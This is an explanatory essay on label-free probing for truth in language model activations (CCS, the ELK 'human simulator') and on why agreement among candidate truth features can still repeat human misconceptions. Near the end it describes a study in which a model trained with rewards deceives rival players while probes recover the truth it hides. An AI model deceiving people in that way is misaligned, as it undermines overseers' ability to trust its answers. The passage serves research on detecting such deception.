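# Sources of diversity among candidate truth features, and which of them escape human misconceptions

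## Candidate truth features and the risk that they all track human belief

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Between receiving a sentence and outputting the next word, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Some of these vary with whether the sentence is true. Since 2022, researchers have tried to read truth directly from activations because a model's output is an unreliable guide to it. A model that predicts human writing well will reproduce human errors, and a model rewarded for convincing answers may produce false answers that convince people.

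A search of this kind can return several candidate truth features, or candidates, which are signals that sort statements into true and false coherently enough that they might be tracking truth. One candidate may track truth, while another may be a human-belief feature, which tracks what people would say is true even when they are wrong. The two give the same labels on nearly every question that anyone can check, but they differ on misconceptions, which are false answers that people hold with confidence. A working truth signal would be most useful on those questions. If every candidate is some form of human-belief feature, they will all agree on a misconception, and their agreement will look like evidence that it is true.

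### Probes, contrast pairs and CCS

Researchers read a property from activations by fitting a probe, which is a small classifier. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and squash the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting one normally requires statements that people have labeled true or false. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels. Where people are wrong, the labels are wrong too, and the probe learns the same error.

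A label-free method fits the probe without using any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS pairs a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with the answer "Yes" in one text and "No" in another, forming a contrast pair, and records the model's activations for each text. The activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this trivial difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true, p(Yes) or p(No).

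Training adjusts the probe to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one pair the CCS loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Alone it has a lazy solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent, and the confidence term penalises that. To get an answer, one averages p(Yes) with 1 − p(No) and checks which side of 0.5 the result falls on. Some possible outputs for the cat question:

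| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85, yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15, no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5, undecided |

The loss is low in the first row, as it should be. It is exactly as low in the second, where the probe's output amounts to "cats are not mammals". Burns and colleagues knew that the loss leaves open which end of the scale means "true", and in their evaluations they took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. (They also sketch a way to settle it without labels.)

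Over ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put a run of wrong answers in front of each question, the accuracy of one model's outputs, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. So the probe was detecting something other than the model's output. But people can answer the questions in these datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, so a feature that tracks human belief would have scored just as well.

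### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues justified the method by suggesting that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth. But swapping p(Yes) and p(No) on a question doesn't change the loss, and the loss doesn't require making the same choice about swapping on every question. A probe could therefore give the right answer about cats and the wrong one about capital cities without increasing the loss.

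Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, yields a probe with the lowest possible loss. The probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. With a slightly corrected confidence term, any probe can be transformed into another that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of yes/no answers.

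The theorems establish that such probes exist, but a linear probe on real activations cannot express every rule, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that training might still find truth. Which feature training finds depends on which are most prominent in the activations. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) partly explain this by training probes with one term of the loss at a time. On a set of statements about cities, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, so a feature's prominence affects the result more than the logical consistency that motivated CCS.

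Farquhar and colleagues then showed that CCS probes can pick up a prominent feature instead of the correct answer, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They first appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance (50%), and a substantial share of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. Next they replaced the word with a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or the reverse, and the probes recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her view of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, reproduced her errors on company texts and were accurate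 on other texts. Two other label-free methods mostly did not show this pattern.

The researchers note that the probe might produce the explicit-opinion result just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice in the prompt. That explanation does not fit the company experiment, where the prompt never states Alice's view of the text.

These are old models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with school maths problems on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language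 Models* (2025) reports a related failure. Its label-free method, which searches for the set of labels that best predict one another, did no better than guessing when the wanted concept was an arbitrary taste for poems that mention the sun.

It is less clear how far a character's beliefs affect a truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction with labelled questions on Gemma 3 and then replayed role-play conversations through the model. The direction flipped for questions on the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones, but the ordering mostly held for general science questions. By contrast, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical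 figures such as Darwin. The model took on the identity in 98% of tests, but scores for falsehoods of the figure's era rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Perhaps long conversations affect truth representations more than this sort of training does. Either way, a character in the prompt is the easy case because an experimenter can remove it and measure again, which is impossible for the influence of the people who wrote the training text.

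A feature that tracks human belief is much harder to distinguish from a truth feature than one that tracks the word "Banana". People who think cats are mammals also reject the claim that cats are not mammals, so a feature that tracks their beliefs passes the negation test, and it will pass most stricter tests of logic too. Information about beliefs also helps a network predict what people write. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists the prevalence of a belief as one of the properties that a truth probe might pick up by mistake.

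### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this worry before CCS existed, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that runs a vault guarding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some plans would make the camera show a diamond that was no longer there. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the picture. So the builders add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

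Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers are identical on the simple cases, so the training data cannot separate them. On a case where the video would fool a person, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues add that labelling errors favour the simulator, because it scores well by reproducing the labeller's mistakes while the translator scores worse for answering correctly.

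A label-free method can't be misled by wrong labels, but it can still find the human simulator. A language model learns to predict human judgements from its ordinary training on text, long before anyone fits a probe. The human-belief feature that a label-free search can turn up is this same simulator.

### Enumerating the candidates

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS work, anticipated this problem and proposed a solution in December 2022. He conjectured that a capable model will consistently represent only a handful of truth-like features, since for most questions it is useful to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would call it true, but not very useful to represent whether a particular celebrity would. He also conjectured that researchers could list these features by finding one direction with low CCS loss, then another with low loss that is uncorrelated with the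 first, and so on, and that the list would include the model's own estimate of the truth. Picking out that estimate would then take very little information. With eight candidates, it would take three yes/no facts, or three bits. Burns imagined needing between one and three bits, though he thought even ten (1,024 candidates) would not make much difference.

He also suggested how we might get a bit of information to choose between the candidates. A superhuman model would know more than people do, so on questions beyond human knowledge, a human-belief feature should be near 50/50, while the model's own estimate should be confident. We would then keep the candidate that is confident on those questions.

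Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list of candidates is short, because a network that predicts internet text has a use for the beliefs associated with political groups, cultures, superstitions and many famous people. Their objection matters less if ten bits of information really are available for choosing among the candidates. A more serious problem is that the confidence test sorts candidates by how they behave where people are ignorant, while the aim is to find one that can be trusted where people are mistaken. The test works if the list holds exactly one pure human-belief feature and one pure truth feature, because the candidate it picks out will also be right where people are mistaken. But a candidate could be confident on questions nobody has considered and still follow people wherever they have a firm view, so it would pass the test and keep every misconception. The list might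 also hold no truth feature at all. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had something like "what a human would say is true" and nothing further.

### Accepting when candidates agree

Without a way to choose one candidate, one can use them all, accepting an answer when every candidate gives it and flagging the question for further work when they differ. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied this rule to a program that translates questions into database queries. The program output an answer only when every translation scheme that fit the training examples gave the same one, and otherwise output "don't know". On a standard set of geography questions, every answer it gave was correct, but it recovered only 59% of the full queries.

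The proof is that if the set includes the true scheme, then whatever all the schemes agree on is what the true scheme gives, and so is correct. For truth features, the equivalent assumption is Burns's third step, that one of the candidates tracks truth. Without that assumption, unanimity guarantees nothing, and how much it still helps depends on how the candidates' errors overlap.

The rule fails on "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves," a misconception from the statements that Sturgeon and colleagues wrote for their Darwin persona. Physicists of the 1880s wrongly took it for granted that light needed a medium to travel in. Suppose a language model's training text stops in 1882, and researchers have carefully found three candidate truth features. The first is a CCS probe, the second is another consistent direction that is uncorrelated with the first over the questions they searched,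 and the third comes from a separate model trained on the same libraries. The first probe outputs 0.95 for the "Yes" version of the aether question and 0.06 for the "No" version, so its loss is under 0.004, which is very low by the standards of CCS. Its averaged answer is 0.945, and the other two candidates give 0.91 and 0.88. Because all three agree, the researchers accept the false statement.

Suppose the same candidates assess a second claim, that species change through natural selection, which is true but was still disputed in 1882. One candidate leans towards the naturalists and outputs 0.8, while another leans towards their opponents and outputs 0.3, so the researchers flag the claim. In this example, the rule has measured how far the people who wrote the training text agreed with each other. Burns's confidence test would not have helped with the aether either, because nobody in 1882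 was at 50/50 about it. Adding a fourth candidate would help only if something in its origin allowed it to output "false" for the aether claim.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes far outperform measures of a model's output confidence on misconceptions chosen to trip models up, though the two were level on ordinary questions. This is good evidence that activations can hold a correction that the output lacks. But the probes learn from labelled examples, and the correction for the paper's opening example, the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, is in every atlas. The model of 1882 had no comparable source to correct the theory of the aether.

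Accepting an answer because candidates agree on it also leads to errors with present-day systems. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each question of a medical exam benchmark from an 8-billion-parameter model. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. Agreement among eight samples from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separately found candidates, so the figure does not carry over directly. Wang and colleagues attribute these unanimous errors to mistakes in the training data that affect every sample, which may be right for some of the 100. On a harder, expert-level test, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous first votes were wrong, and it seems unlikely that doctors hold that many misconceptions. Some of those questions must have been too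 hard for the model. A stronger model might answer those correctly, but if it were trained on the same beliefs, it would repeat the misconceptions with more confidence.

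## Why agreement can leave the error rate unchanged

How much a candidate's agreement is worth depends on two probabilities. The belief-following rate, f, is the probability that the candidate gives the human answer when that answer is false. The error rate, e, is the probability that it gives the wrong answer when people are right. Truth features answer yes/no questions, so a candidate that rejects a false human answer must give the correct one. The candidate is therefore right with probability 1 − f on misconceptions and 1 − e on all other questions.

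### The odds rule

Suppose people are wrong on 10% of some set of questions. Before anyone consults a candidate, the odds that a given human answer is false are 1 to 9. Now a candidate agrees with the human answer. The probability of that was f if the answer is false and 1 − e if it is true, and by Bayes' rule the odds change by the ratio of the two:

new odds that the answer is false = old odds × f / (1 − e)

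Each further candidate that agrees multiplies the odds by its own f/(1 − e), as long as the candidates are independent given whether people are right. That is, if we already know whether the human answer is true or false, learning that one candidate repeated it doesn't change the probability that another did.

If ten candidates with f = 0.95 and e = 0.05 all agree with the human answer, the chance of error is still 10%. Each has a ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1, so its agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and a thousand such candidates would also leave the chance of error at 10%. All ten give the human answer on about 60% of the misconceptions (0.95 to the tenth power) and on about 60% of the questions that people get right, so misconceptions make up a tenth of the questions on which all ten agree with the human answer, the same share as in the whole set.

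The candidates' accuracy does not reveal this, since each is right on 86% of all questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the standard formula for advisers whose errors are independent given the truth. If K advisers with accuracy p all agree, they are right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where q = 1 − p. For ten advisers at 86%, the formula puts the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong at about one in 77 million, but in this example it is one in ten. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

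An eleventh candidate has f = 0.2 and e = 0.2, and it also agrees. Its ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 36, and the chance of error falls to about 2.7%. This candidate is right on only 80% of questions, which makes it less accurate than any of the ten, yet it accomplishes what they could not. The price shows up in a count of 1,000 questions on which the first ten agree:

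| | Human answer false | Human answer true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh agrees | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Eleventh disagrees | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The eleventh flags 26% of the unanimous questions, and about 31% of its flags (80 of 260) are real misconceptions. The other 180 are its own mistakes, so the human answer is right on more than two-thirds of the flagged questions. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough reason to adopt the eleventh's answer.

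### Jurors who see the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each juror is right with the same probability above one half, and the jurors err independently given the facts, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found this result puzzling. The wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and every juror might find the hair convincing evidence of guilt. Adding jurors would not help, because they would all see the same hair.

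Dietrich and List explain that in Condorcet's model, the state of the world (guilty or not guilty) affects each vote directly, as if each juror had separately witnessed the crime. In a courtroom, the state of the world affects the body of evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Condorcet's independence assumption rules out that inference. In Dietrich and List's model, the votes are independent only given the evidence.

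Dietrich and List also define competence differently. They assume that each juror has a better than even chance of casting the ideal vote, which is the vote a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast without knowing the truth. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The same limit applies to unanimous votes. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence misleads in 10% of cases whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous "guilty" vote can never raise the probability of guilt above 90%. A court that convicts only when that probability is above 95% could then never convict on the jury's votes, even with ten million jurors.

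For candidates that come from human writing, the evidence is what people believed and wrote down. Under Dietrich and List's Common Signal condition, the truth makes no further difference to the votes once the evidence is given. A candidate that gives the human answer 95% of the time, whether that answer is true or false, meets this condition. Its f and its 1 − e are both 0.95, so the ten candidates each have a ratio of exactly 1. The eleventh could reach 0.2 and 0.8 only if the facts affected it by some route other than the human answer.

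The comparison with jurors is imperfect because an ideal vote is the best possible reading of the evidence, while popular belief can be a bad one. Human writing also contains measurements, anomalies and minority arguments, from which a good enough reader might work out that most people are wrong. So a candidate from human text need not have a high f on every misconception. But a human-belief feature tracks what people concluded, so adding more such features brings the panel closer to the popular conclusion, even where the text would support a better one.

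A candidate's f can also be slightly below its 1 − e just because people hold some misconceptions less firmly than others. Suppose that, of the 100 misconceptions in 1,000 questions, the candidates repeat 50 firm ones 95% of the time and 50 contested ones 85% of the time. Their average f is 0.9, and e is 0.05 as before. Putting the average into the odds rule gives an error rate of 6.1% after ten agreements and 0.05% after a hundred. The actual rates are 6.9% and 5.3%, and adding more candidates would not bring the rate below 5.3%. After a hundred agreements, the contested misconceptions have dropped out of the unanimous set, and the candidates repeat the firm ones just as often as they give the right answer elsewhere.

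### Three causes of joint error

Candidates can fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them, not only because of human belief. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between a language model's repeated answers to differences in question difficulty. As the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer to each question, even if that answer is wrong.

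Candidates may also share a technical artefact, an error that the measurement method introduces. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure called the mesosome. Biologists concluded it was an artefact when they found that its presence depended on how they prepared the sample. Until then, any number of microscopists using the same preparation could have agreed that the structure was real. The word "Banana" in Farquhar and colleagues' prompts caused a similar error in their probes, and removing it would have fixed the problem.

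A stronger model can overcome difficulty and a cleaner prompt can remove an artefact, but neither removes a misconception that humans share. A model trained on the writing of 1882 could easily answer whether the aether exists, and give the same wrong answer under every wording. Even a sensor with no access to human opinion can be badly calibrated, and a second sensor from the same factory may have the same fault.

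The pattern of wrong answers can sometimes help separate these causes. If models failed only because the questions were hard, we would expect their wrong answers to scatter across the options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper describes the errors as shared misconceptions, which may be correct, but a temptingly worded wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

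In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) separates difficulty from shared wrong answers in a mathematical model of a panel. Liu also measures the "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which panel members from different developers all give the same wrong answer. It was zero on 60 problems from the AIME, a school maths competition, 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes the science figure to shared misconceptions, but the floor was 4.0% on a set of olympiad maths problems, where it is hard to see what popular belief could cause the errors. Liu attributes the 14.3% to the test's format, since wrong answers are bound to coincide sometimes when there are only ten options. Any two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so for truth features we cannot tell from matching errors whether the cause is difficulty or belief.

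Correlations between votes don't identify the cause either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports 174,384 votes by 28 language models to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs, and answers that were either true or plausible misconceptions. For pairs of models from different families with publicly available weights, errors had an average correlation of about 0.6, estimated on a continuous scale underlying the votes. For repeated samples of a single model, the median correlation was 1.00. By the paper's formula for identical voters, if each is right 80% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.6, a majority vote is still wrong about 14% of the time, however many voters are added.

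Even weak correlation severely limits what extra voters add. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. This limit applies whatever causes the correlation, but the right response depends on the cause.

Independence from human error is also different from independence between candidates. A candidate errs independently of people if it is wrong equally often where they are right and where they are wrong (f = e). The eleventh candidate satisfies this, with 0.2 for both. The first ten err independently of one another once we know whether people are right, but their errors depend heavily on human error, so their mutual independence does not help here. Suppose a twelfth candidate also has f = e = 0.2. If it errs independently of the eleventh, its agreement reduces the chance of error from 2.7% to 0.7%. If both rely on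 the same faulty sensor and make identical mistakes, the chance of error remains 2.7%.

### When more agreement makes an error more likely

If f is greater than 1 − e, a candidate's agreement raises the odds that the human answer is false. Additional agreement within a panel of good candidates can also reduce confidence in the answer if they have even a small chance of failing together. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true*, with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that additional supporting evidence can reduce confidence in a hypothesis when systemic failure is possible.

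For example, suppose every candidate truth feature has f = e = 0.2 and errs independently of the others, except on a random 1% of questions, where a shared fault makes all of them repeat the human answer. People are again wrong on 10% of questions.

| Candidates, all agreeing with the human answer | Chance of error without the fault | Chance of error with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
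| 4 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.9% |
| 20 | close to 0 | 4.9% |

If the fault can occur, agreement among four candidates is better evidence than agreement among twenty. Twenty candidates that each err a fifth of the time would all give a correct human answer only about 1% of the time. When they do all agree, the fault is responsible about half the time, and their agreement is then no evidence. With still more candidates, the chance of error climbs back towards 10%. Li and Hai derive a related result for committees. If voters' errors correlate more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones, overwhelming approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a smaller majority.

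### Which differences count

Ten candidates can differ in many ways and still add nothing, so it matters which differences are relevant. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* examines this question for science in general, where researchers often try to confirm a result by obtaining it in different ways. One of its cases is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving about in water. The grains' unusual size and shape might have explained the movement, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. A vital force in living matter might have explained it, so he tried powdered minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx, which moved too. Later experimenters varied the container, the liquid and the lighting. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude from these experiments that movement within the liquid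 was the cause.

On Schupbach's account, a new method is relevantly different if it could have ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier methods had not. We must expect the new method to give the same result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different result if the rival is true. So whether two methods are diverse depends on which rival we want to rule out. Trying a second kind of pollen was a good test of whether the shape of the *Clarkia* grains caused the motion, but it could not test whether a vital force did, because all pollen comes from living plants.

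In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong standard for this kind of diversity. Brown's experiments shared almost everything except the particles, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. Seeing one pollen move also made it more likely that the next would. The experiments fail several formal tests of independence, but they still eliminated the intended rival explanations. Schupbach credits the philosopher Paul Horwich's 1982 work with inspiring an account based on elimination.

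The result to explain is that all the candidate truth features so far classify a statement as true. The favoured hypothesis is that the statement is true, and the rival is that people mistakenly believe it and the candidates track that belief. A new candidate can discriminate between these if it would probably classify the statement as false under the rival hypothesis, which requires a low f, and would probably classify it as true under the favoured one, which requires a low e. Schupbach's formal conditions describe the limiting case, where f/(1 − e) is close to zero. The odds rule also covers imperfect candidates, such as the eleventh, whose ratio is 0.25. None of the first ten could discriminate between the hypotheses in this way, however different their origins.

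A statement can be both true and widely believed, so the two explanations don't contradict each other. Schupbach allows for this, since compatible explanations can still compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Once we accept that the candidates are repeating human belief, their agreement no longer supports the statement, although the statement may well be true. In the worked example, confidence in the human answer therefore stays at the 90% it had before anyone consulted a candidate.

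### Objections to the value of varied evidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2002 and 2003 that the thesis can fail in a probabilistic model of scientific testing where unreliable sources give random reports. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to this assumption and treated unreliable sources as biased in a consistent direction. The thesis then held when he compared full independence with full dependence, but it failed in some cases where sources were partly independent. Consistent bias is the better model of a human-belief feature, because such a feature favours the human answer every time.

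Claveau's exceptions arose only when the sources were very likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier also found exceptions with good sources in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Each of two observable signs appears 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A source with a 75% chance of being reliable reports whether a sign is present. An unreliable source gives the same report every time, and a third of unreliable sources always report "present".

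A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. Checking the same sign again with the same source can only repeat the report, so the probability stays at 79%. A positive report from that source on the other sign lowers it to 67%. Both signs are uncommon even if the hypothesis is true, so positive reports on both make it more likely that the source always reports "present".

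In Claveau and Grenier's model, checking one sign twice gives stronger confirmation than checking two different signs in 28% of the possible parameter settings if both reports share a source, and in 18% if the sources are independent. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For the same choice of signs, sources with fully independent reliability always gave stronger confirmation than sources with fully shared reliability.

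The odds rule survives these objections because it depends on how likely a candidate was to agree if the human answer is false and if it is true, not on variety itself. The counterexample does expose a weakness in seeking variety by testing a single candidate on many implications of a claim. A human-belief feature from 1882 might classify as true the claims that light needs a medium, that the medium fills space and that the Earth moves through it. A physicist of the time would have accepted all three, so the extra answers would be better evidence that the feature tracks physicists' beliefs than that the aether exists.

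## Measuring whether a candidate follows human misconceptions

The odds rule requires two numbers for each candidate, f and e, which we estimate using two sets of yes/no questions. The misconceptions are questions that most people in some chosen group confidently answer incorrectly, and the controls are questions that the same people confidently answer correctly. We run the candidate on both sets. The fraction of misconceptions on which it gives the human answer is an estimate of f, and the same fraction for the controls is an estimate of 1 − e.

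A candidate's f can depend on whose misconceptions we test. Most people in 1882 had probably never thought about the aether, so belief in it was a misconception among physicists but not the public. A candidate that tracked expert opinion would have an f near 0 on popular myths that experts reject and near 1 on the experts' own mistakes.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a candidate gives the human answer on 20 of 100 misconceptions and on 80 of 100 controls. The estimates are then f = 0.20 and e = 0.20, the same as the eleventh candidate's earlier values. With only 100 misconceptions, the 95% interval for f is about 0.13 to 0.29 (by Wilson's formula). The ratio f/(1 − e) is 0.25, with an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.37. If people are wrong on 10% of questions, the candidate's agreement with a human answer lowers the chance that the answer is wrong to between 1.8% and 4.0%.

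Estimating f to within two percentage points would take about 1,500 misconceptions. Even a candidate that repeated none of the 100 could have a true f of nearly 4%. These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same myth provide little more information than one if the candidate tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong.

We need the controls because a low f is easy to get. A candidate that rejects every human answer has f = 0, but it also has e = 1, so it never agrees with an answer and its agreement can't be used as evidence. The controls should also be as hard as the misconceptions. Suppose a candidate is right on 95% of easy questions and guesses on hard ones. With hard misconceptions and easy controls, f would be 0.5 and e would be 0.05. The ratio f/(1 − e) would be 0.53, and it would look as if the candidate's agreement nearly halves the odds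 of error. With equally hard controls, e would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 1, which correctly shows that the candidate's agreement on hard questions is not evidence that an answer is true.

The two sets are hard to match on difficulty. We can't use the share of people who answer correctly, because that share is what separates the sets. We can match on people's confidence, the topic, how much has been written about it, and how many reasoning steps an answer takes.

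The wording has to match too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones in the current two-answer version of TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about misconceptions. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length and the number of negations and hedging words, but not the question. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time. Negation contributed most, presumably because a myth usually asserts something ("cracking your knuckles causes arthritis") and the correction denies it.

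If this classifier errs equally often on true and false answers, it accepts about 31% of the false ones, so we would measure f = 0.31 even though it has no information about the questions' subject matter. Controls with the same style of wording would reveal this, because the classifier would also accept about 31% of the human answers there, making e = 0.69 and the ratio 1. Namjoo and colleagues instead removed the question pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of the original 790. On those, the six features do barely better than chance.

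### Why ordinary accuracy does not reveal f

Accuracy on a general benchmark is a very poor measure of f. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with a correct answer key, and 20 of them are misconceptions. A perfect human-belief feature scores 98%, while a truth feature that makes random errors on 3% of questions scores 97%. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore select the human-belief feature.

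*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using a game in which a language model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) from its instructions. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two are always opposites.

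The results use AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random trial where the bit is 1 above a random trial where it is 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which on rival trials is always the opposite of the true bit. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the activations still contained it.

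A probe that does well on ally trials can still fail on rival trials. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

For truth features, questions that people get right are like the ally trials, because the truth and the human answer coincide, and misconceptions are like the rival trials. If we use only questions that people get right, f could be anything from 0 to 1, and it need not be high. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials still tracked the truth fairly well on rival trials (0.815 and 0.969). We can't tell which sort of probe we have until we test it on questions where the truth and the human answer differ.

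The game is simpler than the real problem because its instructions state the secret bit, so a probe may be reading a retained copy of the bit rather than something the model worked out. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, probes fitted on both kinds of trial could still recover it, but only in later layers, and the models deceived less reliably in those tests. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples as the other probe. Jayabahu points out that this approach needs labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has not been caught deceiving. Measuring f also needs labelled examples, since someone has to know which human answers are false.

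### Burns's test and confident misconceptions

Burns's confidence test would avoid that requirement, because it measures only whether a candidate is confident or near 50/50 on questions beyond human knowledge.

Suppose three candidates assign the following probabilities to the correct answer:

| Candidate | People know the answer | People have no view | People are confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
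| Human-belief feature | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Truth feature | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mixed feature | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Burns's test examines the middle column, where the truth feature and the mixed one look the same.

A mixed feature is plausible. A model trained on the chemistry of 1882 might work out the boiling point of a compound that nobody had yet made by extending a pattern in the boiling points of similar compounds. It could still affirm the aether, because that was the settled opinion in the books of the time. Training a network to predict what well-read people write would encourage it both to extend patterns and to repeat settled opinions.

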